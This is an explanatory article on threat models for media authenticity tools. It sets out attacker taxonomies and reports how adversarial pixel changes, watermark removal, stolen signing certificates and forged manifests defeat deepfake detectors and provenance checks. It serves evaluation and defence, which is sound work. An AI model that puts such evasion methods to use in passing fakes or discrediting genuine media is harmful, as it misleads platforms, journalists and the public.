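# Threat models for media authenticity tools: what attackers want, know and can do, and how evaluations use these categories

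## What is a threat model, and why does an authenticity tool need one?

A media authenticity tool reports whether an image, video or recording is genuine, altered or AI-generated, or where it came from. A threat model states the assumptions made about people who might try to mislead such a tool, including what result they want, what they know about the tool, and what they can change or try. The idea comes from computer security, where nobody can test the claim that a system is "secure" until its maker says against whom. Makers of authenticity tools have more often published an accuracy figure without describing an attacker. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) observe that most detectors of AI-generated images are tested against common image degradations, while tests against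 deliberate attack remain scarce.

The omission matters more now that the tools are public. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026) announced a public checker for images, which the company extended to audio in July. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a similar checker, which the company first limited to journalists and other testers and is now opening to everyone. A survey by the broadcasters' union EBU (2026) also lists tools from Meta and TikTok, and one that Nvidia built for newsrooms. Anyone can use most of these tools, including people who want them to give wrong results.

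### Four kinds of tool

A forensic detector examines only the media itself. It looks for traces that generation or editing leaves in the pixels or sound, so it doesn't need the cooperation of whoever made the file. Most forensic detectors are neural networks trained on large sets of real and generated images, but some need no training. For example, many image generators contain an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, which tends to rebuild its own generator's images more accurately than it rebuilds photographs. Demchenko and colleagues studied three detectors that treat a low rebuilding error as the sign of a fake. Both kinds of detector output numerical scores. According to EBU, Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector gives a score for each frame and a probability for the whole video.

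A watermark detector takes in the same file but checks it for one signal, an imperceptible pattern embedded beforehand, usually by the company that runs the generator. It reports whether the mark is present, sometimes with an identifying number that the mark carries. Operators also need a third result for uncertain cases. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google's image watermark, lists deciding what counts as a positive and when to abstain among the problems of deployment. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns users that very simple pictures and very small edits can leave the result unclear.

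A missing watermark is weak evidence about an image's origin. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a check of images from the social network X for SynthID, a watermark that OpenAI had begun to embed. The check found the watermark in none of the non-AI images and in only 36 of 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Most of the other 164 had no watermark to detect, because watermarked images began to appear in the sample only on 25 April 2026. Finding the watermark in this sample was therefore strong evidence that an image was AI-generated, but failing to find it was almost uninformative. For this reason, OpenAI's public tool draws no definite conclusion when it finds neither a watermark nor a signed record.

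The third kind of tool, the signed provenance validator, checks the signed record. Under the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera, editing program or AI service attaches a cryptographically signed manifest to the file, describing how the media was made and edited. The validator checks that the signature holds and that the media still matches the manifest. docs.rs' *ValidationState*, a documentation page for validator software, lists three outcomes: "Invalid"; "Valid", which means that the manifest is well formed and passes the cryptographic checks; and "Trusted", which also requires that the signer's certificate trace back to a trusted source. None of the three means that the picture is true. C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases every trust decision on the signer's identity, so a viewer who has no reason to believe the signer learns little from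 a valid signature. If a file loses its manifest, which can happen through an ordinary upload or a screenshot, the validator has nothing to check.

The fourth kind, fingerprint lookup, computes a short code (a hash) from the media and compares it with a database of codes from known files, so the file needs no mark or manifest. The tool reports a match or no match. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes "soft" hashes, which stay the same through minor edits. Two different images can share a soft hash, so the Microsoft team recommends that a person review possible matches.

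### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector usually gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to pick the threshold at or above which an image counts as AI-generated. *RAID*, a benchmark of attacked images (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), describes detection this way. This can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a genuine item that the tool flags as synthetic or manipulated, and a false negative is a synthetic or manipulated item that it fails to flag.

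Suppose a detector scores four genuine images at 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and four synthetic images at 0.40, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The errors depend on where the threshold sits:

| Threshold | Genuine images flagged | Synthetic images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.65 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

No threshold eliminates both errors, because one genuine image (0.60) scores higher than one synthetic image (0.40). To describe the detector without choosing a threshold, an evaluator can try all of them and plot the share of synthetic images caught against the share of genuine images flagged. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUC, or AUROC in many papers) equals the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic image scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting half. The eight images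 make sixteen such pairs, and the synthetic image scores higher in fifteen, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means that every synthetic image scores below every genuine one.

The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, and there is little alternative for some, such as the training-free detectors that Demchenko and colleagues tested, which come with no ready threshold. But it averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice, so it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, measured an AUC of 0.914 for a detector called UnivFD on unaltered images. With the threshold set so that 5% of genuine images raised a false alarm, UnivFD caught 65.9% of the fakes. A platform that screens millions of genuine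 photographs would care about the second figure, and would probably want a false-alarm rate well under 5%.

### What a held-out test leaves out

Developers usually measure these quantities on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept apart from the training data. The results estimate how the tool will perform in operation, provided that new inputs follow the same distribution as the data the designer collected. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017, first released in 2014) call this the stationarity assumption. They argue that an adaptive adversary breaks it in ways the designer cannot easily predict. They conclude that ordinary performance testing cannot serve as a security evaluation, and propose a "what-if" analysis in which the designer simulates plausible attacks before release.

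The assumption can fail even when nobody is trying to fool the detector. Eddoubi and colleagues took an older published detector, trained on images from a single early generator, and ran it on images from newer ones. Its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Retraining it on images like those in the test raised its AUC to 0.99. This kind of failure is familiar, and testing on a fresh held-out set is the right way to find it.

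The same team then attacked the retrained detector with full access to its parameters. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, choosing the changes for their effect on the detector's score. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.00. Across the study, high scores on untouched images, including the held-out result, did not imply resistance to attack.

Eddoubi and colleagues tested whether random noise within the same limits would do as much harm as deliberately chosen changes. The noise lowered the AUC by between 9.8% and 15.9% of its starting value, averaged over seven detectors. The chosen changes, prepared on detectors other than the one under test, lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8%, so most of the harm came from how the changes were chosen. The larger changes measurably disrupt the image, and the team does not call them imperceptible.

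A bigger test set doesn't help much either. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will very likely report a perfect score. But an attacker can look for failures deliberately, and if there is an efficient way to find them, their rarity offers no protection.

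### Robustness and security

Image forensics already has terms for this difference. *Counter-Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2012) distinguishes a forensic method's robustness from its security. Robustness is reliability under legitimate processing, such as everyday compression and resizing, while security is reliability when someone has intentionally concealed what they did. What counts as legitimate depends on the setting. Shrinking and compressing a photograph is normal for a website, but a glossy magazine may refuse any loss of quality from its photographers.

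Robustness is necessary for security because attackers can use ordinary processing too. If heavy compression hides the traces of a fake, the attacker needs no further skill. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), which reports on a contest with 337 participants, notes that someone can add degradations on purpose to exploit a detector's weaknesses. But robustness is not sufficient for security. Böhme and Kirchner complained that most authors reported how performance fell with JPEG compression quality, which is a fair guide to average reliability but supports no conclusion about the worst case.

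UnivFD shows how much a detector's performance under ordinary image processing can differ from its performance under attack. Mavali and colleagues first tested it on images put through simulated social-media processing. Its AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.895 after moderate shrinking and compression, and to 0.897 after a much harsher treatment with blur, stronger compression and added noise. The harsh treatment reduced two of the three rival detectors in the study to 0.47 and 0.56, so a buyer relying on a robustness test alone would readily pick UnivFD. But UnivFD's AUC fell to 0.0 when the team altered both real and fake images by at most 8 steps in 255 per pixel value, using changes they had prepared on the three rivals without access to UnivFD.

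The collapse was less severe when the attacked images also went through the simulated processing. UnivFD's AUC then recovered to 0.515 at the moderate level and 0.637 at the harsh one, still far below the AUC of about 0.9 on processed images without an attack. Mavali and colleagues also tried a related attack on HIVE, a closed commercial detector, with 200 images. HIVE's average AUC dropped from 0.989 to 0.766, and the share of fakes it caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 99% to 30%.

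These terms are used inconsistently. Much of the machine-learning literature uses "adversarial robustness" for what Böhme and Kirchner call security, and product descriptions use "robust" or "resilient" for either robustness or security. For example, EBU reports Nvidia's statement that the signals behind its video detector withstand compression and re-encoding, which is a claim about robustness in the narrow sense. The claim may well be correct, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform against a person who wants it to fail. Meta's checker had trouble even with robustness in the narrow sense. Reuters found in July 2026 that it missed some of Meta's own AI-generated images after they had only been cropped.

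### Goal, knowledge and capability

A claim about security therefore has to describe the attacker, and most authors describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is the wrong result or other harm that the attacker wants from the tool. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the tool's design, training data, parameters, secrets and outputs. Capability covers what the attacker can change in the media, how often they can query the tool, and what resources they have. Biggio and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues, and the official taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, all use this division, though the formal schemes subdivide it differently.

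A detector's score depends on assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, even when nobody states them. Young and colleagues speculate that good proprietary detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on content from known generators in a "non-adversarial scenario", meaning that nobody is trying to fool the detector. Most published accuracy figures rest on the same assumption, but it is left unstated.

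Different assumptions about the attacker change the score a great deal. UnivFD scored 0.0 against an attacker who prepared changes on three other detectors at once. With the same limit on how far each pixel value could move, Mavali and colleagues measured 0.18 when they prepared the changes on one well-matched detector, 0.805 when they used a poorly matched one, and 0.662 when they used at most 500 queries to UnivFD itself. The attacker's goal matters too. Mavali and colleagues altered genuine images to look fake as well as the reverse, whereas Demchenko and colleagues altered only the fakes, which they considered the practical case, so the two studies' AUCs do not measure the same thing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different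 ones.

Another reason to state the threat model first, according to Carlini and colleagues, is that a security claim without one often cannot be proved wrong. If a developer says only that a detector resists attack, they can respond to any successful attack by saying it was not the kind they had in mind. Once the developer writes down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, a single successful attack within those limits refutes the claim.

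## How do the standard schemes classify attackers?

Evaluators of authenticity tools use categories from two lines of research. One, in machine learning, began with the question of how someone might mislead spam filters and network security programs that learn from examples. The other, in image forensics, began with the study of people who retouch photographs and then hide the retouching. Evaluators need both because the machine-learning schemes describe in more detail what an attacker knows and controls, while the forensic schemes describe in more detail what the attacker wants the picture to look like.

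### Three axes from network security

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, which labels network events as normal or hostile.

The influence axis separates attacks on training from attacks on the finished system. In a causative attack, the attacker changes what the system learns by altering its training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and looks for existing weaknesses, for example by probing the system. The security violation axis classifies attacks by the harm they do. An integrity attack gets hostile input classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless. The specificity axis, which Barreno and colleagues treat as a continuous spectrum,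 runs from targeted attacks, in which the attacker cares about one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, in which any input from a broad class will do.

The axes apply easily to forensic detectors. Getting a fake past a finished detector is an exploratory integrity attack, while corrupting the developer's training images so that the detector later misses the fake is a causative one. Barreno and colleagues also reserved the word "attack" for actions against the learning system and called the hostile events it was meant to catch "intrusions". By this definition, a deepfake is part of an attack only when someone does something to mislead the detector, so a test set of ordinary deepfakes contains no attacks, however convincing they are.

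Four years later, the same group revised the violation axis in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), tying integrity attacks to false negatives and availability attacks mainly to false positives. One of their examples is a merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders. Under the 2010 definitions, getting a single genuine video flagged as fake is a targeted availability attack. It hardly fits the 2006 version, in which even a targeted availability attack had to make the system unusable for some person or service.

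Each axis has two ends, so the scheme yields eight classes of attack. None of them depends on what the attacker knows. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, and often something about the training data, because they would rather overestimate attackers than underestimate them. That assumption is reasonable for a designer, but an evaluator needs to distinguish between attackers who know different things. For example, Mavali and colleagues' attacks on UnivFD did very different amounts of damage depending on which other detectors the researchers had used to prepare the changes. All of those attacks were exploratory and indiscriminate, and the scheme puts them in the same class.

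### From a class of attack to a model of the attacker

Biggio and colleagues kept the three axes but built them into a model of an attacker who rationally pursues a goal, given what they know and can change. They express the goal as an objective function, a quantity the attacker tries to maximize or minimize. For an indiscriminate integrity attack, it could be the fraction of malicious samples that the classifier accepts. They also include privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier. The objective function can also account for an attacker who wants to use as few queries as possible.

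Knowledge has five components in this model, and capability has four:

| Part of the model | Component | What it means for a forensic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training data | Which real and fake images the developer used |
| Knowledge | Feature set | Which properties of an image the detector measures |
| Knowledge | Learning algorithm and type of decision function | How the developer trained the detector, and what kind of classifier it is |
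| Knowledge | Decision function and its parameters | The trained weights and the threshold |
| Knowledge | Feedback | The label or score that comes back for a submitted image |
| Capability | Influence | Whether the attacker can affect training or only new submissions |
| Capability | Class shares | Whether the attacker can change the proportion of fakes, and by how much |
| Capability | Samples | How many training and test items of each class the attacker controls, and which |
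| Capability | Features | Which properties of those items the attacker can change, and how far |

Attackers who can change the class shares can get more fakes past a detector without altering any file to deceive it. Suppose that a detector misses 10% of fakes and that fakes make up 10% of uploads to a platform. Missed fakes are then 1% of all uploads. If attackers flood the platform until fakes make up 80% of uploads, missed fakes rise to 8% of all uploads.

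Some of the knowledge components overlap in modern detectors. A neural network usually learns its own features, so an attacker who has its parameters also has its features. But when a developer trains a small classifier on top of a publicly available network, an attacker may know the features exactly without knowing any of the classifier's parameters.

The evaluator uses the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability to derive an attack strategy, which quantifies how the attacker changes the class shares, what fraction of each class they alter, and how they alter the features. An attacker with a single fake x, for example, might look for an altered version x′ with the lowest possible "fake" score s(x′), while keeping its distance from the original, d(x, x′), within a limit ε. This attack alters one fake and no genuine items, and leaves the class shares unchanged.

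This level of detail lets Biggio and colleagues construct test data for an attack that nobody has yet seen. They split the data distribution into the share of each class, p(Y), and the distribution of features within each class, p(X|Y). The evaluator changes only the parts that the attack affects and assumes that the rest still follows the original distribution. Ordinary held-out tests make this stationarity assumption about all the data.

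The derived strategy is the best one available to a perfectly rational attacker with the stated knowledge, and a real person may do much worse. The model also has no separate entry for time, money or skill. Biggio and colleagues mention that attackers need more of these against a well-designed system, but an evaluator who wanted to compare a hobbyist with a well-funded team would have to describe the difference in terms of knowledge and capability.

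### The NIST taxonomy

The most official scheme is NIST's. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) was written to unify earlier classifications under one terminology, which NIST plans to update every year. It divides AI systems into predictive and generative ones. A forensic detector is predictive because it assigns labels or scores, even if the images it examines come from generative systems. The scheme then separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage, which roughly corresponds to Barreno and colleagues' division between causative and exploratory attacks.

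Attackers of predictive systems have one of three objectives. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its purpose and produce the predictions the attacker wants. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information about the training data or the model.

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

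- training data control, the power to insert or modify training samples
- model control, the power to change the model's parameters
- testing data control, the power to alter what the deployed model receives
- label limit, which marks whether the attacker can set the labels of training samples
- source code control, the power to modify the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses
- query access, the power to submit inputs and see predictions

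"Label limit" is a restriction rather than a power. An attacker under this limit can add images to the training set but has to accept the labels that someone else gives them. Without the limit, the attacker can add a fake image and label it "genuine".

There are three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the developer's chosen settings). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals. Grey-box attackers fall in between, and may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Three levels are easier to use than five separate components, but they lose information. Both of those grey-box attackers get the same label, although the one with the parameters can calculate the effect of a change and the other has to estimate it. The black-box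 label also covers both attackers who can query the tool and those who cannot.

NIST and Barreno and colleagues define "availability" attacks differently. If someone gets a genuine video labelled as fake, the system has produced the prediction the attacker wanted, which fits NIST's definition of an integrity violation. Under Barreno and colleagues' 2010 definitions, the same act is an availability attack. NIST's availability category centres on access to the service and includes energy-latency attacks, which need only query access. Two evaluators could therefore both report that they tested "integrity attacks" when only one had tried to get genuine media flagged as fake.

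The three objectives can also be steps in one plan. An attacker might query a detector until they can build a working copy, which counts as a privacy compromise called model extraction. They may want the copy only as a surrogate for developing fakes that evade the original. An evaluator who tested each objective separately would miss this connection.

The taxonomy does not grade attacks by size. "Testing data control" covers both a change of one brightness step in a few pixels and a complete repainting of the image, and "query access" covers both ten queries and ten million. Vassilev and colleagues also leave conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies. This omission matters a good deal for tools that depend on a secret key but little for a detector that anyone can download.

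### What forensic researchers classify

Spam filters and intrusion detectors have an obvious hostile class, but media forensics covers a wider range of questions, including which camera took a picture, so its researchers classify attackers' goals differently. In *Digital Image Forensics*, Gloe and Kirchner list three goals for someone attacking a forensic method: to hide their tampering with an image, to prevent an examiner from identifying its true origin, or to make it appear to come from a different source. They describe early experiments showing that attackers could mislead both a method that identifies cameras by their sensor noise and a method that detects resizing and similar operations.

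Forging a particular origin is harder than suppressing the real one. Böhme and Kirchner point out that a forger generally has to remove the traces of the real source and also add convincing traces of the false one. A forger who only inserts another camera's noise pattern leaves a distorted version of the original camera's pattern in the image, and a thorough examiner may find it suspicious that two cameras match. Suppressing an origin can be legitimate, for example when a whistle-blower wants to publish a photograph without revealing whose camera took it.

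Böhme and Kirchner put all of this in one formal definition. A forensic algorithm assigns each image to a class, such as "original", "processed" or "taken by camera 7". The algorithm is vulnerable if an attacker can turn an image I into an image J that it assigns to a different class, under two conditions. Both images must represent the same scene about equally well, and the attacker must have a reasonable chance of finding the change with limited computation. The first condition is much looser than a cap on pixel changes, because strong compression may satisfy it while altering nearly every pixel.

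They then classify attacks by where they happen. In a post-processing attack, the attacker makes the forgery, then alters the finished file to conceal it. In an integrated attack, the attacker changes the process that makes the image, so that the telltale traces never form or the traces of another source appear instead. One example they give is modified camera firmware. For AI-generated media, the equivalent would be a generator adjusted to leave fewer traces.

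Post-processing attacks correspond to testing data control in the NIST taxonomy. Integrated attacks have no good counterpart there, because machine-learning researchers usually describe an attacker who perturbs an existing sample, whereas an integrated attack produces only one file. Böhme and Kirchner note that one can always imagine an unconcealed version and a step that turns it into the real one. But an evaluator cannot measure the size of an imaginary change or check whether the detector would have caught a version that never existed. The perturbation budget and the attack success rate, as most papers define them, therefore don't make sense for integrated attacks.

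Böhme and Kirchner also separate targeted attacks, which exploit the weaknesses of one forensic algorithm, from universal attacks, which try to keep enough of the image's statistics plausible to mislead tools the attacker has never seen. Universal attacks are harder, and combining all the known targeted attacks does not generally produce one, because they interfere with each other. Ordinary lossy processing can serve as a crude substitute for a universal attack, but the file can then no longer pass as an untouched original.

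These categories cover attackers' goals well but their knowledge poorly. Böhme and Kirchner say that a targeted attacker usually knows the algorithm, but they define no levels between knowing it and not knowing it. They also classify attacks only by what happens to the image under examination, so their categories leave out attacks that corrupt a detector's training data.

### A game between detector and attacker

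An attack tailored to one detector may fail as soon as the developer changes it. Böhme and Kirchner therefore proposed a measure of success that does not depend on any particular detector. It compares the probability distribution of attacked images with that of the images the attacker wants to imitate. If the distributions are identical, no examiner can tell the two kinds of image apart, whatever method they use. But nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so nobody can calculate the measure for real images.

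Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi, signal-processing researchers at the University of Siena, made the problem solvable by simplifying it. Their 2013 paper, *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, describes Böhme and Kirchner's measure as an implicit first step towards the equilibrium of a forensic game, and then defines such a game. Its best-known form is the source identification game. The defender receives a sequence of n symbols, such as pixel values, and decides whether a source X, such as a camera, produced it. The attacker takes a sequence from another source Y, perhaps an image generator, and alters it so that the defender will attribute it to X.

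The defender must keep the probability of rejecting a genuine sequence below 2^(−λn), where n is the sequence's length and λ is a positive number, so this limit shrinks exponentially as sequences get longer. The attacker may change the sequence by an average of at most L per symbol. The attacker tries to raise the probability that the defender accepts an altered sequence, and the defender tries to lower it. To make the game tractable, Barni and Tondi let the defender use only the frequency of each symbol, as in a histogram of pixel values, and not the symbols' order.

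With this simplification, the defender has a strategy that is best for long sequences whatever the attacker does, and it requires no knowledge of Y. The defender measures how far the observed frequencies P are from those of the genuine source, P_X, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖P_X) = Σ P(a) log[P(a)/P_X(a)], where the sum runs over all symbols a. The defender accepts the sequence if the divergence is below λ minus a correction that shrinks to zero as n grows. A rational attacker can predict this and uses the allowed distortion to make the divergence as small as possible.

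Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, used this solution to determine when two sources stop being distinguishable. The answer depends on the earth mover distance between their frequency distributions. If the distributions are pictured as two piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where the work of changing one symbol into another is the distortion that the change causes. The defender can make both kinds of error vanish as the sequences get longer only while L is smaller than this distance. Barni and Tondi call this critical value of L the security margin.

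Their simplest example uses sources that emit only 0s and 1s, and measures distortion as the share of symbols that the attacker changes. Suppose 70% of the symbols from X are 1s, compared with 50% from Y. The security margin is the difference, 0.2. An attacker who may change 20% of the symbols in a sequence from Y can turn 0s into 1s until 70% of the sequence consists of 1s, which leaves no sign of the attack in the defender's histogram. An attacker who may change only 10% can reach 60%, which the defender can still distinguish from 70% in a long enough sequence.

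Random noise of the same strength doesn't do this damage. If a noisy channel flips each of Y's symbols with a probability of 20%, about as many 1s become 0s as the reverse, and the share of 1s stays at 50%. Barni and Tondi use this case to distinguish a test's security from its robustness. The contrast is an idealised version of the gap that Eddoubi and colleagues found between random noise and chosen changes on real detectors.

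The result holds under several changes to the rules. If both sides know X only through a sample of its output, the attacker does better at any fixed λ, but the security margin stays the same. Barni and Tondi also solved a version that limits the largest change to any single symbol rather than the average change, which is closer to the per-pixel limits in recent tests of detectors. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) extends the game by letting the attacker tamper with the defender's training sample as well, which it calls "causative", a term from machine learning. It defines the blinding corruption level as the fraction of corrupted training samples at which the defender can no longer reliably tell the sources apart. An attacker who can replace genuine training samples needs fewer corrupted ones than an attacker who can only add fake ones.

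A security margin calculated from two sets of photographs should not be applied to a neural detector. The theory assumes that symbols are independent, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and detectors rely on those relations. Barni and Tondi acknowledge that the attacker's changes may also introduce dependencies between symbols, which a defender limited to a histogram cannot detect. A better detector might therefore catch an attack that exceeds the margin, and a badly trained one might fail long before the attacker reaches it. The game also assumes that genuine sequences are unaltered at test time, so it does not cover attackers who want to trigger false alarms on them. I think the theory still shows that whether two sources can be distinguished under attack depends on L, the limit on how much the attacker may change, so the question cannot be answered until L is specified.

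### One deepfake under each scheme

Suppose someone has swapped a public figure's face into real footage and wants a video platform to leave the result unlabelled. The platform runs a forensic detector on every upload. The uploader can submit trial versions and see whether each one gets a label, but knows nothing about the detector's internals and cannot influence its training. They limit their changes to the finished video so that viewers will still accept it as the same scene.

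| Scheme | Goal | Knowledge | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Integrity violation, targeted at one video | No category | Exploratory |
| Biggio and colleagues | Lowest possible "fake" score for one video | Feedback only | No influence on training; one fake test item; class shares unchanged; picture and sound may change while the scene stays the same |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity violation | Black-box | Testing data control and query access |
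| Gloe and Kirchner; Böhme and Kirchner | Hide tampering | No levels; the attack is targeted, because the uploader tunes it to this detector | Post-processing |
| Barni and Tondi | Highest probability that the defender accepts a fake | Statistics of genuine video, exact or from a sample | Average change of at most L per symbol |

The rows agree on the general character of the attack, but a small change to the case can alter one row without affecting the others. If a generator had produced the whole video, the machine-learning rows would stay the same, but the goal in the forensic row would change from hiding tampering to hiding the video's true origin. If the uploader had adjusted the generator instead of the finished file, only the forensic row would change.

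Barni and Tondi's row doesn't fit the uploader's knowledge well. Their attacker knows the statistical properties of genuine material and can work out the defender's best strategy from them, whereas the uploader has only a series of labels from a detector that may be far from optimal. All the rows also describe an attack on a single classifier, but a platform may combine a detector with a watermark check, a provenance validator and human reviewers.

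### Three meanings of "targeted"

The word "targeted" appears twice in the table with different meanings. For Barreno and colleagues, it means that the attacker cares about particular samples, here one video. NIST uses the word the same way in "targeted poisoning", which means corrupting training data to change the result for a few chosen samples. For Böhme and Kirchner, "targeted" means that the attack exploits one particular forensic method.

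Much of the literature on neural networks uses a third meaning, in which the attacker wants a particular output. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, distinguish four goals. The attacker may want to reduce the classifier's confidence, cause any wrong classification, produce some input that gets a chosen classification ("targeted misclassification"), or give a specific existing input a chosen classification ("source/target misclassification"). Carlini and colleagues note that other researchers call the last goal "targeted" too. In experiments on handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues made a network classify a digit as another digit of their choice in 97.1% of attempts, changing about 4% of the input features on average.

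When a classifier chooses among ten digits, forcing a particular wrong answer is much harder than forcing any wrong answer. This difference disappears with a detector that reports only "genuine" or "fake", because a fake has just one possible wrong answer. The difference matters again for a tool that names the camera or generator behind an image, since avoiding the right name is a different task from getting a particular wrong one. Confidence reduction also matters if the tool can report an uncertain result, because "unclear" may be enough for the attacker.

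An attack can be targeted in one of the three senses without being targeted in the others. Software that makes any AI-generated picture pass one named detector is indiscriminate in Barreno and colleagues' sense but targeted in Böhme and Kirchner's. A single forged photograph made to withstand every forensic tool is targeted in Barreno and colleagues' sense but not in Böhme and Kirchner's. If an evaluation report says only "we tested targeted attacks", it could mean either of these, or an attempt to make an image appear to come from a particular camera. It is safer to name the sample, output or forensic method that the attacker was targeting.

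## What might an attacker want from an authenticity tool?

An attacker may want an authenticity tool to pass a fake as genuine, flag genuine media as fake, or credit media to the wrong source. They may want to keep anyone from finding out where a file came from, or to put the checking service out of action. They may also want to learn the tool's parameters or secrets, usually to make another attack easier. A tool that withstands attacks with one of these six goals can still fail badly against attacks with another.

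In their report for Microsoft, Young and colleagues sort attacks on signed provenance, watermarks and fingerprint lookup into three categories:

- Misattribution or mischaracterisation makes media appear to come from someone who did not create it, or makes authentic media appear synthetic or the reverse.
- Removal strips out a manifest or watermark, or changes the media until its fingerprint no longer matches, so that people can use the file without restrictions or doubt its origin.
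- Denial of service overloads a validation service or makes it unavailable.

The first category covers three of the six goals. An evaluator has to split it up because accepting a fake and rejecting a real photograph are opposite errors. The goal of learning secrets has no category of its own, although the Microsoft team discusses it as a risk of public watermark detectors.

### Passing a fake as genuine

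Tests of forensic detectors usually focus on this goal, but attackers can also pursue it against signed provenance. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack exploited a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera to get a valid signature on a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

Young and colleagues describe a similar case, "AI Faked as Authentic", which is one of two "reversal" attacks in their report. The attacker replaces an AI image's manifest with one stating that a camera captured it, signed with a stolen certificate. A validator can catch this if its list of trusted signers is up to date, but someone must first have noticed and reported the theft. Otherwise, even a validator that shows only high-confidence results may display the false claim.

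Removing the evidence that an image is AI-generated does not by itself make it pass as genuine. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) trained forensic detectors to recognise the output of six watermark removal attacks. One attack removed the watermark from 334 of 500 images and another from only 2 of 186, yet the detectors could tell both sets of attacked images from clean ones. Each detector was trained on output from the same attack it was tested on, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar removal methods.

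The harm from a missed fake also depends on the tool's reputation. Young and colleagues point out that people trust a detector more the better it performs, so they are more likely to believe a very good detector when it is wrong.

### Making genuine media look fake

Someone who appears in an embarrassing video may want a platform to label it as synthetic. Mavali and colleagues included this case in their attacks on forensic detectors.

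False positives also occur without an attacker. In October 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, reported that Google's public SynthID detector had labelled five images posted by politicians as made or edited with Google AI, which the politicians denied. Google then changed the tool, which now returns "Unsure" for all five. Full Fact describes the original results only as likely false positives because it could not prove that nobody had edited the images. Evaluators need to know how often such errors happen without an attack, or they may blame an attacker for all of them.

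An attacker can also discredit a genuine photograph without causing a false positive. In Young and colleagues' other reversal scenario, "Authentic Faked as AI", someone makes a trivial edit to a real photograph with an AI tool, which adds a signed record stating, accurately, that AI modified part of the image. A good validator shows the original image and the changed region, so viewers can see that the edit doesn't matter, but a poor one reads only the watermark and reports that the picture is AI-generated or modified.

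The report "Edited with AI" can be true and still mislead people. It describes how someone made the file, while most viewers want to know whether the event in the picture happened. The same words apply to a photograph with a speck of dust removed and to one with a different face pasted in.

Ordinary phone users can now produce this ambiguity by accident. According to Mynavi News' *自分が撮影した写真なのに「SynthID」が検出されました!?* (2026), iPhones running iOS 27.2 or later embed SynthID in a photograph when the owner uses AI to shift the viewpoint or extend the scene beyond the frame. Erasing a large area can also add the watermark, but cropping does not. The watermark is useful because some of these edits invent part of the picture. But Google's detector does not show which parts of a file AI produced, as Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* notes, so a viewer cannot tell whether AI
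 extended the edge of a real scene or made up the event it shows.

Young and colleagues also describe an attack that leaves the genuine file untouched. The attacker uses a generator to make a close synthetic copy of a real image. A detector correctly identifies the copy as synthetic, and the attacker cites this result to dispute the original.

### The liar's dividend

Because convincing fakes exist, dishonest people have an excuse to dismiss true evidence as fake. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) explains that researchers named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2018. Someone who exploits this benefit may not need to attack any tool.

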